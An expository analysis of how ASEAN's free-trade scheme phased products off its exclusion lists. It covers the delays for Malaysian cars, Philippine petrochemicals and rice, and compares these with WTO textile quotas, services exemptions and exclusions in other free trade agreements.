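Suppose a government brought a vegetable with a 40% tariff under the tariff-cutting scheme on 1 January 2003, the last permitted date. It could keep the 40% rate through 2005, but then had to cut it to 30% or less in 2006, 20% or less in 2009, and 5% or less on 1 January 2010. The rules therefore required only 20 points of cuts before the final deadline. For very high tariffs, most of the cut could wait until then. A government that began at 60% could comply and still have 35 points left to cut on the last day.

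The protocol lists each country's sensitive products by name and customs code. Thailand listed seven, including coffee, potatoes and cut flowers. Brunei listed 14, all coffee or tea. Laos listed 88, from live pigs to tobacco, many more than its richer neighbours.

### The counts as membership grew

Vietnam joined ASEAN in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, and Cambodia in 1999. Each brought its own set of lists, so the totals for the whole group are a misleading measure of progress. The 1995 figures, except those for the Inclusion List, are calculated from published percentages.

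| Year of the lists | Members | Inclusion List | Temporary Exclusion List | Sensitive List | General Exception List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 6 | 38,388 (89%) | about 3,070 | about 1,240 unprocessed farm products, not all sensitive | about 430 |
| 1998 | 9 | 45,603 (82%) | 8,789 | 379 | 892 |
| 2001 | 10 | 55,680 (85%) | 8,660 | 829 | 360 |

The temporary list appears to have nearly tripled by 1998, during a programme to empty it, largely because of Laos and Myanmar, which together accounted for about two thirds of that year's total. ASEAN's *The Eleventh AFTA Council Meeting* (1997) records 2,820 temporary exclusions for Laos, or 79.4% of its tariff schedule, and 2,987 for Myanmar. The 2001 figure, from ASEAN's *Joint Press Statement* (2000), includes Cambodia, which had begun with 3,523 temporary exclusions.

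Meanwhile, the original members were submitting their yearly instalments. In October 1997 the council recorded that every country had submitted the instalments due. In a later statement on the 1998 cuts, ASEAN noted that two remained, for 1999 and 2000, as the 1994 schedule required.

Part of the last instalment did not move on time. In November 2000 the governments adopted a protocol that let a member delay moving some products. ASEAN's *Joint Press Statement on the Protocol Regarding the Implementation of the CEPT* (2000) limits the delay to the final batch of manufactured products still on the temporary list at the end of 1999. If the earlier instalments moved as reported, about four fifths of the original list had left on time. According to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement of the Nineteenth Meeting* (2005), the six original members had nothing left on their temporary lists once Malaysia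 moved its cars on 1 January 2005, five years after the deadline.

The newer members had further to go but moved quickly. Laos is a particularly useful case because its temporary list worked as a queue even though it initially covered most of the economy. By September 2005 Laos had moved all its manufactured products off the list, although its schedule of tariff cuts ran until 2008. Myanmar by then had only 1.26% of its tariff lines on the temporary list. Vietnam was due to move its remaining products off the temporary and sensitive lists on 1 January 2006, and Cambodia was due to clear its temporary list by 2007.

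After a product left the list, its tariff had to follow the schedule for cuts, so it did not immediately become cheap to import. In 2005, 87.81% of the newer members' tariff lines were on the Inclusion List, but only 71.05% of those had tariffs of 0–5%. For the six original members, 98.99% of Inclusion List lines had tariffs in that range, and most of the rest had only recently come off another list. The six members' average tariff under the scheme had fallen from 12.76% in 1993 to 1.87%.

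### What remained excepted

Country figures for 2005 appear in Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Developments in the Implementation of the CEPT Scheme*. The number left out is the difference between each country's total and its Inclusion List:

| Country | Total tariff lines | Lines left out | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10,705 | 0 | 100% |
| Thailand | 11,030 | 0 | 100% |
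| Philippines | 11,059 | 46 | 99.6% |
| Malaysia | 12,130 | 87 | 99.3% |
| Indonesia | 11,153 | 125 | 98.9% |
| Brunei | 10,702 | 778 | 92.7% |
| All six | 66,779 | 1,036 | 98.5% |

Brunei accounted for three quarters of the excluded lines. Malaysia's 87 were alcoholic drinks, arms and ammunition, which it intended to exclude permanently. Arms fit the security ground, and a government could defend excluding alcohol on moral or health grounds. Because the temporary lists were empty, most of the other lines were probably general exceptions too, although a few may have been farm products that had not yet been included.

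Some exceptions may have been harder to justify. In 2005 ministers approved a review of the General Exception Lists to make them "more consistent" with the agreement. Malaysia's Ministry of International Trade and Industry described the aim as ensuring that each exclusion had a permitted reason. The share of the original members' tariff lines outside the scheme then fell from about 1.5% to 0.6% by 2009, according to figures in the ministry's *Status of Tariff Reduction under ASEAN Free Trade Area* (2015). If the total number of lines stayed similar, about 400 would have remained outside the scheme, down from 1,036. The review may explain part of the fall. If so, governments removed products even from a list with no end date once they had to give reasons for excluding them.

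The group's total of general exceptions had already dropped from 892 to 360 between the 1998 and 2001 lists. That drop is weaker evidence of opening, because governments may have moved some of the products to the Sensitive List, which grew by 450 lines over the same period. Cambodia, the only country to join in between, accounts for little of that growth, since it had just 50 sensitive products in the 1999 protocol.

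By 2009 the four newer members had 98.31% of their tariff lines in the scheme, and 93.15% of those had tariffs of 0–5%. These figures predate the 2010 deadline for sensitive products, so they cannot show whether the original members met it. ASEAN replaced the scheme with the ASEAN Trade in Goods Agreement in 2009, according to the Centre for International Law's treaty record.

### Lines and trade

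The number of tariff lines is a poor measure of economic importance. Included products made up about 89% of tariff lines in late 1995, but the 1997 council statement valued exports of these products at $62.6 billion in 1996, or 80.4% of all exports among members. The other 11% or so of lines therefore covered about a fifth of the trade, which means excluded products were on average more heavily traded than included ones.

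The first instalment did not visibly change this. The statement gives the 1995 share as 62.6%, which would imply a very large improvement in one year, but its own dollar figures ($56.3 billion out of $68.7 billion) give 82%, as do figures for the first half of 1995. The move of 682 lines at the start of 1996 therefore coincided with a slightly lower share of trade. Exports of other goods may have grown faster for unrelated reasons, but the products in that instalment can hardly have been among the most traded.

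Countries also divide the same goods into different numbers of lines. In the 1999 protocol, rice takes up eight lines in Malaysia's schedule and four in Indonesia's, so Malaysia would appear to have done twice as much by opening the same market. Some industries also have more product categories than others. Textiles and clothing made up about 45% of the fast track in 1993. A government could report thousands of open lines for clothing while using a handful of lines to protect a large car industry.

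### Why most lines moved

The fixed instalments gave each government an annual target, and the council checked the submissions every year. Before 1994, the only check was a review years away. According to ASEAN, Inclusion Lists grew by 321 lines between December 1992 and September 1993, less than half the size of the first compulsory instalment. The comparison is rough because governments were still finalising their lists in the earlier period, but it suggests that the 1994 rule sped up additions to the lists.

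Publication also let exporters look up a product and see whether a neighbouring government was behind schedule. In 1995 the ASEAN Secretariat offered businesses a diskette with the consolidated product list and its ten-year schedule of cuts. From 2001 ASEAN provided free spreadsheets that also showed each excluded product and the ordinary tariff on it. Most of the original members' temporary exclusions had ended by then, so the free spreadsheets can explain little of those members' progress, though they may have helped with the newer members'.

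Excluding a product also put a country's own exporters at a disadvantage. If Indonesia kept a plastic on its temporary list, Indonesian makers of that plastic could not claim the lower tariff in Thailand, even if Thailand had opened its own market. Exporters therefore had a reason to press their government to end the exclusion. But an industry that sold only at home lost nothing under this rule, and such industries were probably the ones that most feared competition, so the rule put the least pressure on governments where they most wanted to delay.

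The agreement relied on talks rather than punishment to secure compliance, and it set no fine. A member that broke a commitment faced consultations, then a discussion in the council and, if necessary, among the economic ministers.

Some of the cuts might have happened without the scheme. Singapore's average tariff was already 0.36% in 1993, and the council noted in 1995 that members were lowering tariffs on their own. For many tariff lines, the scheme only confirmed a policy the government had already chosen. This explanation is weaker for products on the temporary lists, because governments had chosen them as the ones they were not ready to open.

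The same agreement also required members to remove non-tariff barriers, such as licences and product standards, within five years of a product's receiving the lower tariff. This promise is a better test of how much the lists mattered. In 1995 the council aimed to finish the removal by 2003, but in September 2005 members still had no agreed list of barriers to work through. Ministers were still approving criteria for deciding which measures counted as barriers, and they asked officials to propose a work programme.

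Customs surcharges, extra fees charged at the border, were easier to identify, and the council reported that members had removed all of them from included products by the end of 1996. The other barriers were also harder to deal with, since a safety standard can protect consumers as well as local producers. Even so, the governments had largely kept the promise they had broken down into numbered products and yearly instalments. They were still working out what the other promise covered two years after its target date.

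## Cars, petrochemicals and rice: delays under the ASEAN lists

Some ASEAN governments delayed opening their most protected industries. Malaysia kept its cars on the Temporary Exclusion List until 2005, and the Philippines suspended its tariff cuts on certain plastics from January 2003 to January 2006. Both countries used a November 2000 protocol that allowed such delays. Rice had looser rules from the start, and in 2007 ASEAN let members postpone meeting them. The Philippines still charged a 15% tariff on imported rice in late 2025.

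### How a government could ask for a delay

In May 2000 ASEAN's economic ministers agreed to allow "limited flexibility" in emptying the temporary lists. ASEAN based the procedure on Article XXVIII of GATT, the world trade agreement, which governs how a country can withdraw a tariff promise and compensate its suppliers. ASEAN's *Protocol Regarding The Implementation of The CEPT Scheme Temporary Exclusion List* (2000) sets out these steps:

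1. The government checks that the product qualifies. It must be a manufactured product that was still on the temporary list on 31 December 1999, or on a later date for the newer members. The government can keep it on the list or, if it has already moved, suspend its tariff cut.
2. The government writes to the AFTA Council, naming the product, the length of the delay and the "real problems" it faces.
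3. Officials from all members discuss the request. The government also negotiates separately with the product's principal or substantial suppliers within ASEAN, and may offer them compensation. Where possible, it must extend the same compensation to every other member.
4. The council decides whether to allow the delay and for how long. The whole process can take no more than 180 days.
5. If there is no agreement by then and the government goes ahead anyway, suppliers that took part in the talks can withdraw trade concessions of equal value. They have 90 days to do so and must give 30 days' notice.
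6. The council reviews the delay every year. When the problem is over, the government must notify the other members and end the delay within 30 days. Compensation then stops.

A delayed product normally rejoined the scheme at the tariff it would have reached without the delay. A government that postponed a cut from 10% to 5% for two years therefore had to go straight to 5% when the two years ended, and could not push back the rest of the timetable. The main suppliers could agree to a gradual reduction instead.

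The 180-day limit applied only to the negotiations, and the protocol set no maximum length for a delay. It also did not define "real problems" or a "substantial" supplier. These gaps left room for argument about who deserved compensation.

### Malaysia's cars

Malaysia was the first to use the protocol. Its government controlled both national carmakers, Proton and Perodua, which together had about 75% of the domestic market. Just Auto reported that Malaysia charged tariffs of 42% to 300% on imported cars. ASEAN members were supposed to cut their car tariffs to 0–5% in 2003, but the others agreed to let Malaysia wait until 2005 and then cut only to 20%. This arrangement resembles the gradual return that the protocol allowed.

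Thailand, a major car producer, stood to lose the most. In 2001, it apparently gave Malaysia until 10 August to offer trade concessions as compensation. WardsAuto reported that Thailand planned to retaliate by mid-October if it rejected Malaysia's offer. Malaysian officials replied that the delay would hardly affect Thailand compared with Japan and South Korea, the main sources of imported cars. This was a weak defence, because Thailand might have sold many more cars without tariffs of up to 300%. The two countries were still negotiating in September 2002, and it is unclear whether Malaysia ever compensated Thailand.

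When Malaysia's cars entered the scheme in January 2005, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry set the tariff at 20% for finished cars and zero for kits assembled locally. It cut the rate for finished cars to 15% that October and promised 0–5% by January 2008. By July 2006 the tariff was already 5%, according to The Philippine Star's *Malaysias new policy on auto tariff worries Asean neighbors* (2006).

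However, as Malaysia cut the tariff, it raised excise, a tax on goods sold within a country. Only local carmakers had paid excise until the government extended it to imported cars from 2003. In January 2005, when import duties on cars from ASEAN countries fell from 70–190% to 20%, excise rose from 60–100% to 90–250%. The government said the increase would replace lost revenue.

An excise favours local producers only if they pay less of it than importers do. Just Auto reported that Malaysian carmakers would continue to receive excise rebates, at least for the first half of 2005, and that the government would then switch to an incentive scheme. The following example shows how much the rebates could matter by comparing an imported and a local car, each worth $10,000 before tax and taxed at the lowest rates. It assumes that excise applies to the price including import duty, and it uses a hypothetical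 rebate of half the excise.

| Price after tax | Before January 2005 | From January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Imported car | $27,200 | $22,800 |
| Local car, no rebate | $16,000 | $19,000 |
| Local car, half the excise refunded | $13,000 | $14,500 |

Without rebates, the imported car's price premium over the local one would have fallen from 70% to 20%. With the half rebate, it would have fallen from 109% to 57%. On these assumptions, the tax change reduced the protection of local carmakers, but the rebates preserved much of it.

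The Philippine Star reported in 2006 that Malaysia also capped imports of finished cars at 10% of total production volumes, required importers to be at least 70% government-owned, and calculated duty on its own valuations of the cars. None of these barriers would have appeared in a count of products on the Inclusion List.

Malaysia's neighbours responded by withholding their own tariff cuts. Indonesia suspended the lower tariff on Malaysian vehicles in July 2005, saying that Malaysia had withdrawn its promise to open its own market. In November it restored the lower tariff for kits but not for finished cars, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Peraturan Menteri Keuangan Nomor 111/PMK.010/2005* (2005). The order recognised only kits as having rejoined the scheme, although Malaysia said it had moved finished cars on the same day. In August 2006, after Malaysia's formal delay had ended,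 its trade minister, Rafidah Aziz, was still calling for Thailand to give Malaysian cars the 5% rate. Thailand had reportedly refused because carmakers had to register for approvals in Malaysia, according to The Star's *Rafidah* (2006).

### Philippine petrochemicals

The Philippines told the AFTA Council in September 2002 that it might delay tariff cuts on petrochemicals, and formally requested the delay in December. According to The Philippine Star's *RP move to defer cuts in petrochem duties may backfire* (2003), Trade Secretary Manuel Roxas argued that imports were rising, two plants had closed, and factories had used 36% of their capacity in 2001, down from 53% in 1999. He wanted two years for the industry to modernise.

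On 9 January 2003 President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo suspended the cuts on 11 tariff lines, including polyethylene, PVC and plastic ropes. *Executive Order No. 161* (Office of the President of the Philippines, 2003) fixed their tariffs at 7% or 10% for 2003 and 2004, instead of the 5% due that month. Under the protocol, the suspension should have begun only when the AFTA Council approved it, but the Philippines apparently acted before then, since members were still arguing about the suspension in April.

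Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand sought compensation. They also argued that the products were in effect back on the temporary list, so the Philippines should lose the lower tariffs on its own exports. The Philippines replied that the rules did not address this question.

The Philippines also disputed that the three countries deserved compensation, because it did not consider them principal or substantial suppliers. Roxas hinted at a trade war. The Philippine Star's *RP may be headed for a trade war* (2003) claimed that the tariff scheme had no provision for compensation, but the protocol the Philippines was using did. Singapore's trade minister, George Yeo, had described his country as the Philippines' most important Southeast Asian supplier of petrochemicals. Even if he was right, Singapore could have been a small supplier compared with countries outside ASEAN, and the protocol did not specify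 how much trade a country needed to qualify.

Malaysia agreed to the suspension by June 2003. In a letter quoted in The Philippine Star's *Malaysia backs RP bid for petrochem tariff wall* (2003), Rafidah asked the affected countries to settle the matter quickly and did not request compensation for Malaysia. She expected the 5% rate to return after 31 December 2004. Singapore reached a compensation agreement with the Philippines in August 2003. It is unclear whether Thailand received anything.

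The Philippines compensated Singapore with tariff cuts. In May 2004, *Executive Order No. 316* (Office of the President of the Philippines, 2004) temporarily cut the tariffs on base oil for lubricants and on polyisobutylene, a synthetic rubber, from 3% to zero. Other ASEAN countries could also use the zero rate if they applied the scheme to the same products.

By November 2005 the Philippines had paid Singapore about $609,000 of an estimated $7.5 million in compensation, and a trade official thought the rest might take until 2011. He said in The Philippine Star's *RP to compensate Singapore for high tariffs on 11 petrochem products* (2005) that most tariffs within ASEAN were already falling, so the Philippines had few tariff cuts left to offer as compensation. The government also wanted credit for other petrochemicals that had entered duty-free, and Plastemart reported a disagreement with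 Singapore over how much these should reduce the bill.

The suspension lasted a year longer than planned. In 2005 a cabinet-level committee recommended ending it, but new members then decided to review the recommendation, according to The Philippine Star's *Lowering of tariff on petrochem resins deferred anew* (2005). Arroyo restored the scheduled cuts on 12 January 2006.

Pressure from Philippine plastics manufacturers probably mattered more than the compensation to Singapore. The only operating resin producer, JG Summit Petrochemical, could not supply all the resin they needed, and the tariff made imports expensive. The Philippine Star's *GMA expected to sign EO on lower petrochem tariffs early next yr* (2005) gave an estimate that the industry's troubles had cost the government 3.8 billion pesos in taxes in 2004, nearly $70 million at the exchange rate of the time and about nine times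 the compensation for all three years. Investors had also failed to go ahead with the plant the tariff was meant to help, a naphtha cracker that would have turned a product of crude oil into the raw materials for plastics.

Arroyo left a way to restore the protection. *Executive Order No. 486* (Office of the President of the Philippines, 2006) allowed the tariffs to return to 7% and 10% once a naphtha cracker was in commercial operation. *Executive Order No 704* (2008) extended this to plants that made the same materials with other technology. Neither order required a new request to ASEAN before the tariffs went back up. It is unclear whether the government ever used the clause.

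### Rice

The 1999 protocol on farm products put rice in a "highly sensitive" category for Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, so they never had to reduce their rice tariffs to the usual 0–5%. They had to bring rice into the scheme by 2005 and finish cutting by 2010, but ASEAN let Indonesia and Malaysia stop at 20% and left the Philippines' final rate "to be determined". Laos and Myanmar, which were poorer, put rice on the ordinary Sensitive List and so agreed to reach 0–5%.

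The three countries could also restore their ordinary tariffs if rice imports rose sharply. The 1999 protocol defines the trigger as V = A3 × (1 + ASG) × (1 + DG). A3 is average yearly imports from ASEAN over the three years before the most recent one. ASG allows 10% for growth in ASEAN's share of imports, and DG allows 2% for growth in domestic consumption. If A3 was 1 million tonnes, the trigger was 1.122 million. Because A3 is an average of earlier years, steady growth of about 6% a year would be enough to reach the trigger.

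In August 2007, more than two years before the final deadline, ASEAN created another exception. Its *2007 Protocol to Provide Special Consideration for Rice and Sugar* (2007) lets a member request a waiver in "exceptional cases". The government must justify its request, provide three years of import figures and indicate how it will reduce the tariff. If the AFTA Council grants a waiver, it must state its reasons and how long the waiver will last. The Council reviews the waiver every year and can continue, modify or end it.

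On paper, that review is stronger than the one in the 2000 protocol, which did not spell out a power to end a delay. But the 2007 protocol rules out compensation, has no clause letting exporters withdraw equivalent concessions, and sets no maximum length for a waiver. Exporting countries can ask for talks, including about continued market access, and can use ASEAN's general dispute procedure.

The Philippines signed the protocol and gave notice one month later that it would use it. All ASEAN members agreed to a waiver in August 2008, then asked for a schedule with a final rate and date. According to The Philippine Star's *RP wants 35% tariff on rice maintained until 2015* (2009), the Philippines had wanted protection until 2018 but shortened this to 2015 at Thailand's request. It proposed a tariff of 40% until 2014 and 35% in 2015, a reduction of only five percentage points.

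In January 2010, Brown and Johnston (2010) reported that the Philippines would let in 360,000 tonnes of Thai rice a year without a tariff. This was similar to compensation for Thailand, although the protocol allowed it only as continued market access. Analysts expected private buyers to leave part of the allowance unused because Vietnamese rice was much cheaper. The Philippines did not breach the agreement by keeping its high tariff, since members had not yet agreed on a ceiling.

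ASEAN was stricter about moving other products into the highly sensitive category. NTUC Phl's *RP to renege on Asean tariff pledge* (2009) reports that the Philippine sugar industry wanted sugar moved there from the Sensitive List, but other members objected that no ASEAN agreement allowed this. The Philippines still charged 38% on sugar in August 2009, when the rate should already have fallen to 28%. It could still seek relief under the 2007 protocol, which also covered sugar.

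The Philippines kept to its rice schedule. Its Bureau of Customs calculated rice duty at 35% in 2015, down from 40% the year before (*NFAs Issuance of Certificate of Eligibility*, 2015). The rate was 15% at the end of 2025. From January 2026, the government planned to raise it by five percentage points for every 5% fall in world rice prices and lower it by the same amount for every 5% rise (Bloomberg, *Top Rice Importer Philippines Sets Rules on Tariff Changes*, 2025). The tariff would therefore have no final rate. For Indonesia and Malaysia, the 1999 end rate was 20%, but the rates they now charge are unclear.

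The exception has also outlasted the original trade agreement. ASEAN's *2010 Protocol to Amend the Protocol to Provide Special Consideration for Rice* carried it into the agreement that replaced the tariff scheme, and the protocol also extended the import trigger to sugar. In September 2024 the Philippines asked to keep the special terms in the next revision, according to woman.ph's *Philippines Bats For Retaining Special Terms On Rice, Sugar In ATIGA Review*. ASEAN governments signed the revised agreement in 2025, and it takes effect 18 months after signature. It is unclear whether they kept the terms for rice.

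### The price and length of each delay

| | Malaysia's cars | Philippine petrochemicals | Philippine rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of delay | Thailand demanded compensation, but payment is unclear | About $7.5 million owed to Singapore | No compensation, but a duty-free allowance for Thailand |
| End date set near the start | 2005, at a 20% tariff | 31 December 2004 | None when members approved the waiver |
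| Main injured party | Thailand | Singapore | Thailand |
| Outcome | 5% by July 2006, with other barriers remaining | 5% in January 2006, with a clause for raising it again | 15% in late 2025, then linked to world prices |

Of the three, Philippine rice became a permanent exemption. ASEAN granted the waiver as an exceptional measure but never fixed a date for reaching 0–5%. The Philippine government later cut the tariff from 35% to 15%, but there was still no such date, and the government could raise the tariff again. Indonesia and Malaysia were more candid about their 20% end rates, which nobody had presented as steps towards 5%.

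Malaysia's exemption for its car tariff was temporary, although the country kept part of the restriction under other names. It still charged excise on cars in November 2025, when the government was consulting carmakers about changes to the tax on locally assembled vehicles (MarkLines, *Malaysian Govt. consults on OMV/402 excise changes*, 2025). The protection depended on who received rebates, so the tax alone is not evidence that Malaysia still favours its own carmakers.

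### Whether the escape clause weakened the schedule

Critics of the 2000 protocol feared that one delay would encourage others. Ernest Bower, head of the US-ASEAN Business Council, warned in September 2002 that further exceptions would make investors less confident about every industry. Yeo was less worried about petrochemicals than about the "signalling effect", according to the AFP report *RP mulls shielding petrochemicals despite AFTA* (The Philippine Star, 2002).

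The petrochemical dispute partly bore them out. When Roxas resisted paying, he pointed out that the Philippines had not asked Malaysia for compensation over cars. He later hoped that Malaysia would return the favour, and Rafidah made no demand in her letter. Because both governments wanted delays, each had a reason not to press the other for compensation, which made delaying cheaper for both.

Roxas replied to critics that the Philippines was using a procedure the members had agreed on. Ministers added that the six original members had already cut tariffs to 0–5% on 96.24% of the products on their Inclusion Lists. The protocol covered too few products to undo most of this progress. Both governments that used it reached 5% about three years late.

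Without the protocol, Malaysia might have kept its car tariffs. It owned controlling stakes in the companies that competition would hurt, and the trade agreement imposed no fines. Thailand could have complained, but it would have had no agreed date for the market to open and no specific right to withdraw concessions over the delay. It is therefore plausible that the escape clause prevented an open breach over cars and petrochemicals, though nobody can know what either government would have done without it.

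The argument is weaker for rice. The 2007 protocol also kept the Philippines within the rules, but it did so by relaxing them. The lack of compensation may not explain the different result. Rice was politically harder to open than plastics, and the Philippines had paid less than a tenth of Singapore's bill shortly before it ended the petrochemical delay. The lack of an end date may have mattered more. In January 2005 the Philippines was visibly late in cutting its plastics tariffs, but its rice tariff had no deadline for reaching 5%.

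## Temporary exclusions in other trade agreements

ASEAN never set a date for Philippine rice to reach the ordinary low tariff. The treaties that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 set ten-year limits on import quotas for textiles and on exemptions from equal treatment in services. The textile quotas ended on the date set in the treaty, but WTO members were still reviewing services exemptions in 2023.

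### Textile quotas

Before 1995 several rich countries limited how much yarn, cloth and clothing they would buy from each developing country. They did so under the Multifibre Arrangement, which allowed quotas that ordinary trade rules would have ruled out. When the WTO opened, the United States, Canada, the European Union and Norway had 81 such agreements with other members, containing more than a thousand quotas. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* gave importing countries ten years to bring the whole trade under ordinary rules. They had to free products from the special regime in four stages and let the remaining quotas grow faster in the meantime:

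| Stage begins | Share of 1990 imports to free, at least | Running total | Growth of a quota that had grown 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% | 7.0% a year |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% | 8.7% a year |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% | 11.0% a year |
| 1 January 2005 | everything left | 100% | quotas end |

Importing countries also had 60 days to report every quota they maintained, and any quota they failed to report ended at once.

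The early stages opened much less trade than the percentages suggest. Governments calculated the shares from their imports of all the textile products in the agreement's annex, including products they had never restricted. A government could therefore fill a stage with goods that already entered freely. Raghavan (1994), in *Textiles*, reported that the United States and the EU both did this in the first stage, listing only products under no quota. Each stage had to include some yarn, fabric, made-up goods such as bed linen, and clothing, but the agreement set no minimum for any of the four. It also measured imports by volume, so a government could meet its percentage with a lot of cheap yarn and little clothing.

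*Agreement on textiles and clothing*, a guide to the treaty of the same name, found that importers had lifted restrictions on only a limited number of products in the first two stages. The rules let them wait until the last day to free products that made up as much as 49% of their 1990 imports. Importers had counted unrestricted products toward the early stages first, so the share of quotas left until the last day was probably much larger. ASEAN's rules closed this loophole by requiring instalments to come from the excluded products themselves.

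The agreement sped up quota growth by multiplying the old growth rates, which helped some exporters more than others. A 100-tonne quota that had been growing at 6% a year would have reached about 234 tonnes by 2004, compared with 179 at the old rate. One that had been growing at 1% would have reached about 116 tonnes, compared with 110. The tightest quotas therefore stayed tight until they ended, though countries with very small quotas got some relief by moving to the next stage's growth rates early.

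All this made the last day harder for importing countries, because their most protected producers faced the whole change at once. The agreement and every quota under it nevertheless ended on 1 January 2005. Its final article reads in part, "There shall be no extension of this Agreement." A WTO committee reviewed progress before the end of each stage but had no power to move the final date. If a member broke its commitments on related matters such as tariffs, the WTO's dispute body could adjust quota growth as a penalty, but it could not change the final date either. To keep the quotas, importing countries would have needed a new deal with the exporting countries, which had waited ten years for them to end.

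During the ten years, an importing country could still impose a new quota if a sharp rise in imports from a particular country was causing or threatening serious damage to its industry. It first had to consult the exporting country, and it could not set the quota below the recent level of trade. A supervisory body then examined the case. The quota could last at most three years, could not be extended, and ended sooner if the product moved to ordinary rules.

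China, the largest exporter, faced limits for longer. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted terms that let other members limit its textile exports until the end of 2008. After Chinese exports surged in early 2005, the EU and China agreed in June to limit ten product categories until the end of 2007. In November, the United States and China agreed to limits that would run until the end of 2008. These limits covered fewer products than the old quotas and also had end dates. Ordinary tariffs on textiles remained after the quotas ended. But governments kept their main promise, which was to abolish a whole class of restrictions by a named day, and anyone could check whether they had done so.

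### Exemptions in services

The basic rule of the WTO's services agreement is most-favoured-nation treatment. If a government gives one member's banks an advantage in a sector the agreement covers, it must give the same advantage to every other member's banks. Some governments already had arrangements they wanted to keep, such as film co-production treaties with a few countries. Each government could list exemptions once, either when the agreement took effect or, if it joined the WTO later, when it joined.

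An annex of the WTO agreement sets the limit on these exemptions: "In principle, such exemptions should not exceed a period of 10 years." "Should" is weaker than the "shall" used in the textiles treaty, and "in principle" weakens the clause further. The annex adds only that the exemptions are open to negotiation in later trade rounds.

Another paragraph of the annex ends exemptions automatically, but only on the date the government wrote into the exemption, so it does not apply to exemptions without a definite date. The ten-year limit was therefore strict only for governments that chose to bind themselves, and was close to a recommendation for the rest.

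*MFN Exemptions Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (Adlung and Carzaniga, 2009) reports close to 500 measures exempted by more than 90 members, counting the EU's twelve older members as one. The agreement was 14 years old by then, and governments had offered only limited changes in the negotiations. According to undated WTO training material, countries that joined after January 1995 listed 192 exemptions, and only Oman, Mongolia and the Kyrgyz Republic listed none. These totals come from lists, so they do not show how many of the measures governments still use.

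The annex requires a review of every exemption granted for more than five years. The WTO's services council, on which all members sit, must examine whether the conditions that made the exemption necessary still exist and set the date of any further review. The annex does not require the council to end an exemption when those conditions no longer exist. Because a review can end with no decision except the date of the next one, a government can give a weak justification without losing its exemption.

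The council has held several reviews of the exemptions. The WTO's *Trade in services* (2011) records that the third began in 2010, and describes the exemptions as "supposed to be phased out over time". Another followed in 2016. According to the WTO, members agreed in December 2022 to repeat the 2016 review's procedure of exchanging written questions and answers. The WTO also reported that the council decided in June 2023 to wait until 2028, when the agreement will be 33 years old, before choosing a date for the next review. The discussion continued that October, when some members stressed the importance of eventually reducing the exemptions.

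Britain's list shows how long such entries can last. When the UK government (2018) prepared its own list of exemptions for after Brexit, it started from the EU's list of 15 April 1994, which it called the authentic text of Britain's current exemptions. It described its changes as purely technical. An entry meant in principle to last about ten years could pass to a separate WTO list after 24 years without anyone having to justify it again.

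Adlung and Carzaniga attribute part of this to the rule that a government cannot add an exemption after it has joined, even for a measure it forgot to list. Governments therefore have a reason to keep exemptions that have served their purpose, since they could never get them back, and to interpret old ones broadly. They can also avoid the ban through a regional trade agreement, which may depart from equal treatment with no time limit. Adlung and Carzaniga suggest that a more flexible approach might work better. They could be right about exemptions nobody uses any more, since a government would give these up more readily if it could apply again. The argument is weaker for exemptions that still protect someone, because letting governments add new ones would increase the total without ending any of the old ones.

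### Lasting exclusions in free trade agreements

Two broader studies suggest that leaving products out is normal in trade agreements. Deardorff (2018), in *Sensitive Sectors in Free Trade Agreements*, examined agreements that took effect between 1994 and 2003. He defined a sector as sensitive if members still charged each other tariffs on its products under the agreement, and he measured this in two ways. First, he calculated the percentage of a country's tariff lines that still carried a duty. Second, he took the highest tariff in each six-digit product group, averaged those above zero, and compared the average before and after the agreement.

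The second measure is useful because governments can open nearly everything and still keep their highest barrier. Suppose a country has ten tariff lines, nine at 5% and one at 85%, and signs an agreement that abolishes the nine lower tariffs. By the first measure it has opened 90% of its lines, but by the second its average positive tariff has risen from 13% to 85%, because only the 85% tariff is left.

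*Exempted sectors in free trade agreements* (Deardorff and Sharma, 2021) reports that almost all participants exclude at least a few products, and that the tariffs they keep on these products are often the highest they charge any country. Deardorff and Sharma suggest that governments exclude industries whose producers seem especially vulnerable to competition from the partner country. This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because the industries with the highest tariffs have always lobbied best.

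Deardorff's measures alone do not separate temporary exclusions from permanent ones. Many agreements cut tariffs over a decade or longer, so a tariff line that still carried a duty in the year of the data might have been due to fall to zero later.

Crawford (2012), in *Market Access Provisions on Trade in Goods in Regional Trade Agreements*, followed tariff schedules to the end of their transition periods. She surveyed 192 agreements in force in November 2010 and could measure market opening in 65 of them, which contained 162 tariff schedules. By the end of the transition, most of these schedules would remove tariffs on at least 85% of product groups and at least 85% of pre-agreement trade. For industrial goods, most would pass 90%. The tariff-free shares for farm goods were much lower, both at the start and at the end.

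She used a strict test, counting a six-digit group as open only if every product in it was. Counting groups instead of national tariff lines could still raise or lower the result. In the agreement between Japan and Mexico, Japan freed 87.1% of its national tariff lines but 91.1% of six-digit groups, while Mexico freed 94.1% of its lines but only 90.9% of groups. Japan therefore appears less open than Mexico by tariff lines but slightly more open by groups.

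The results for farm goods also raise doubts about what "sensitive" means, because many governments opened the same markets to one partner and closed them to another:

| Country | Farm product groups freed for a less favoured partner | Farm product groups freed for a more favoured partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | none for India | over 97% for Australia and China |
| Egypt | 13% for Norway, Iceland and Switzerland | over 90% for the EU |
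| Morocco | under 20% for Turkey | over 90% for the United States |
| China | under 20% for Pakistan | at least 90% for Chile and New Zealand |
| Serbia | under 5% for Turkey | over 80% for the EU |

In the table, the trading partner seems to matter at least as much as the product in determining what a government protects. Switzerland, though, comes close to protecting its farm goods against everyone, having freed less than 40% of its farm product groups in each of the seven agreements Crawford examined. The EU and the United States had large markets to offer in return, which may explain what Egypt, Morocco and Serbia gave them, but market size does not explain why China opened so much more to Chile than to Pakistan. A partner's own exports could matter too, although Crawford found that some countries protected farm goods whether or not the partner was good at producing them.

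The survey has two limits as a test of whether governments kept their promises. The 65 agreements had all gone through a WTO transparency procedure and supplied full data, so they are mostly recent and not a random sample. More importantly, a schedule records the tariff a government promised for the final year. Some of those years were still ahead when Crawford wrote, and she could not check whether customs officers would charge the promised rate.

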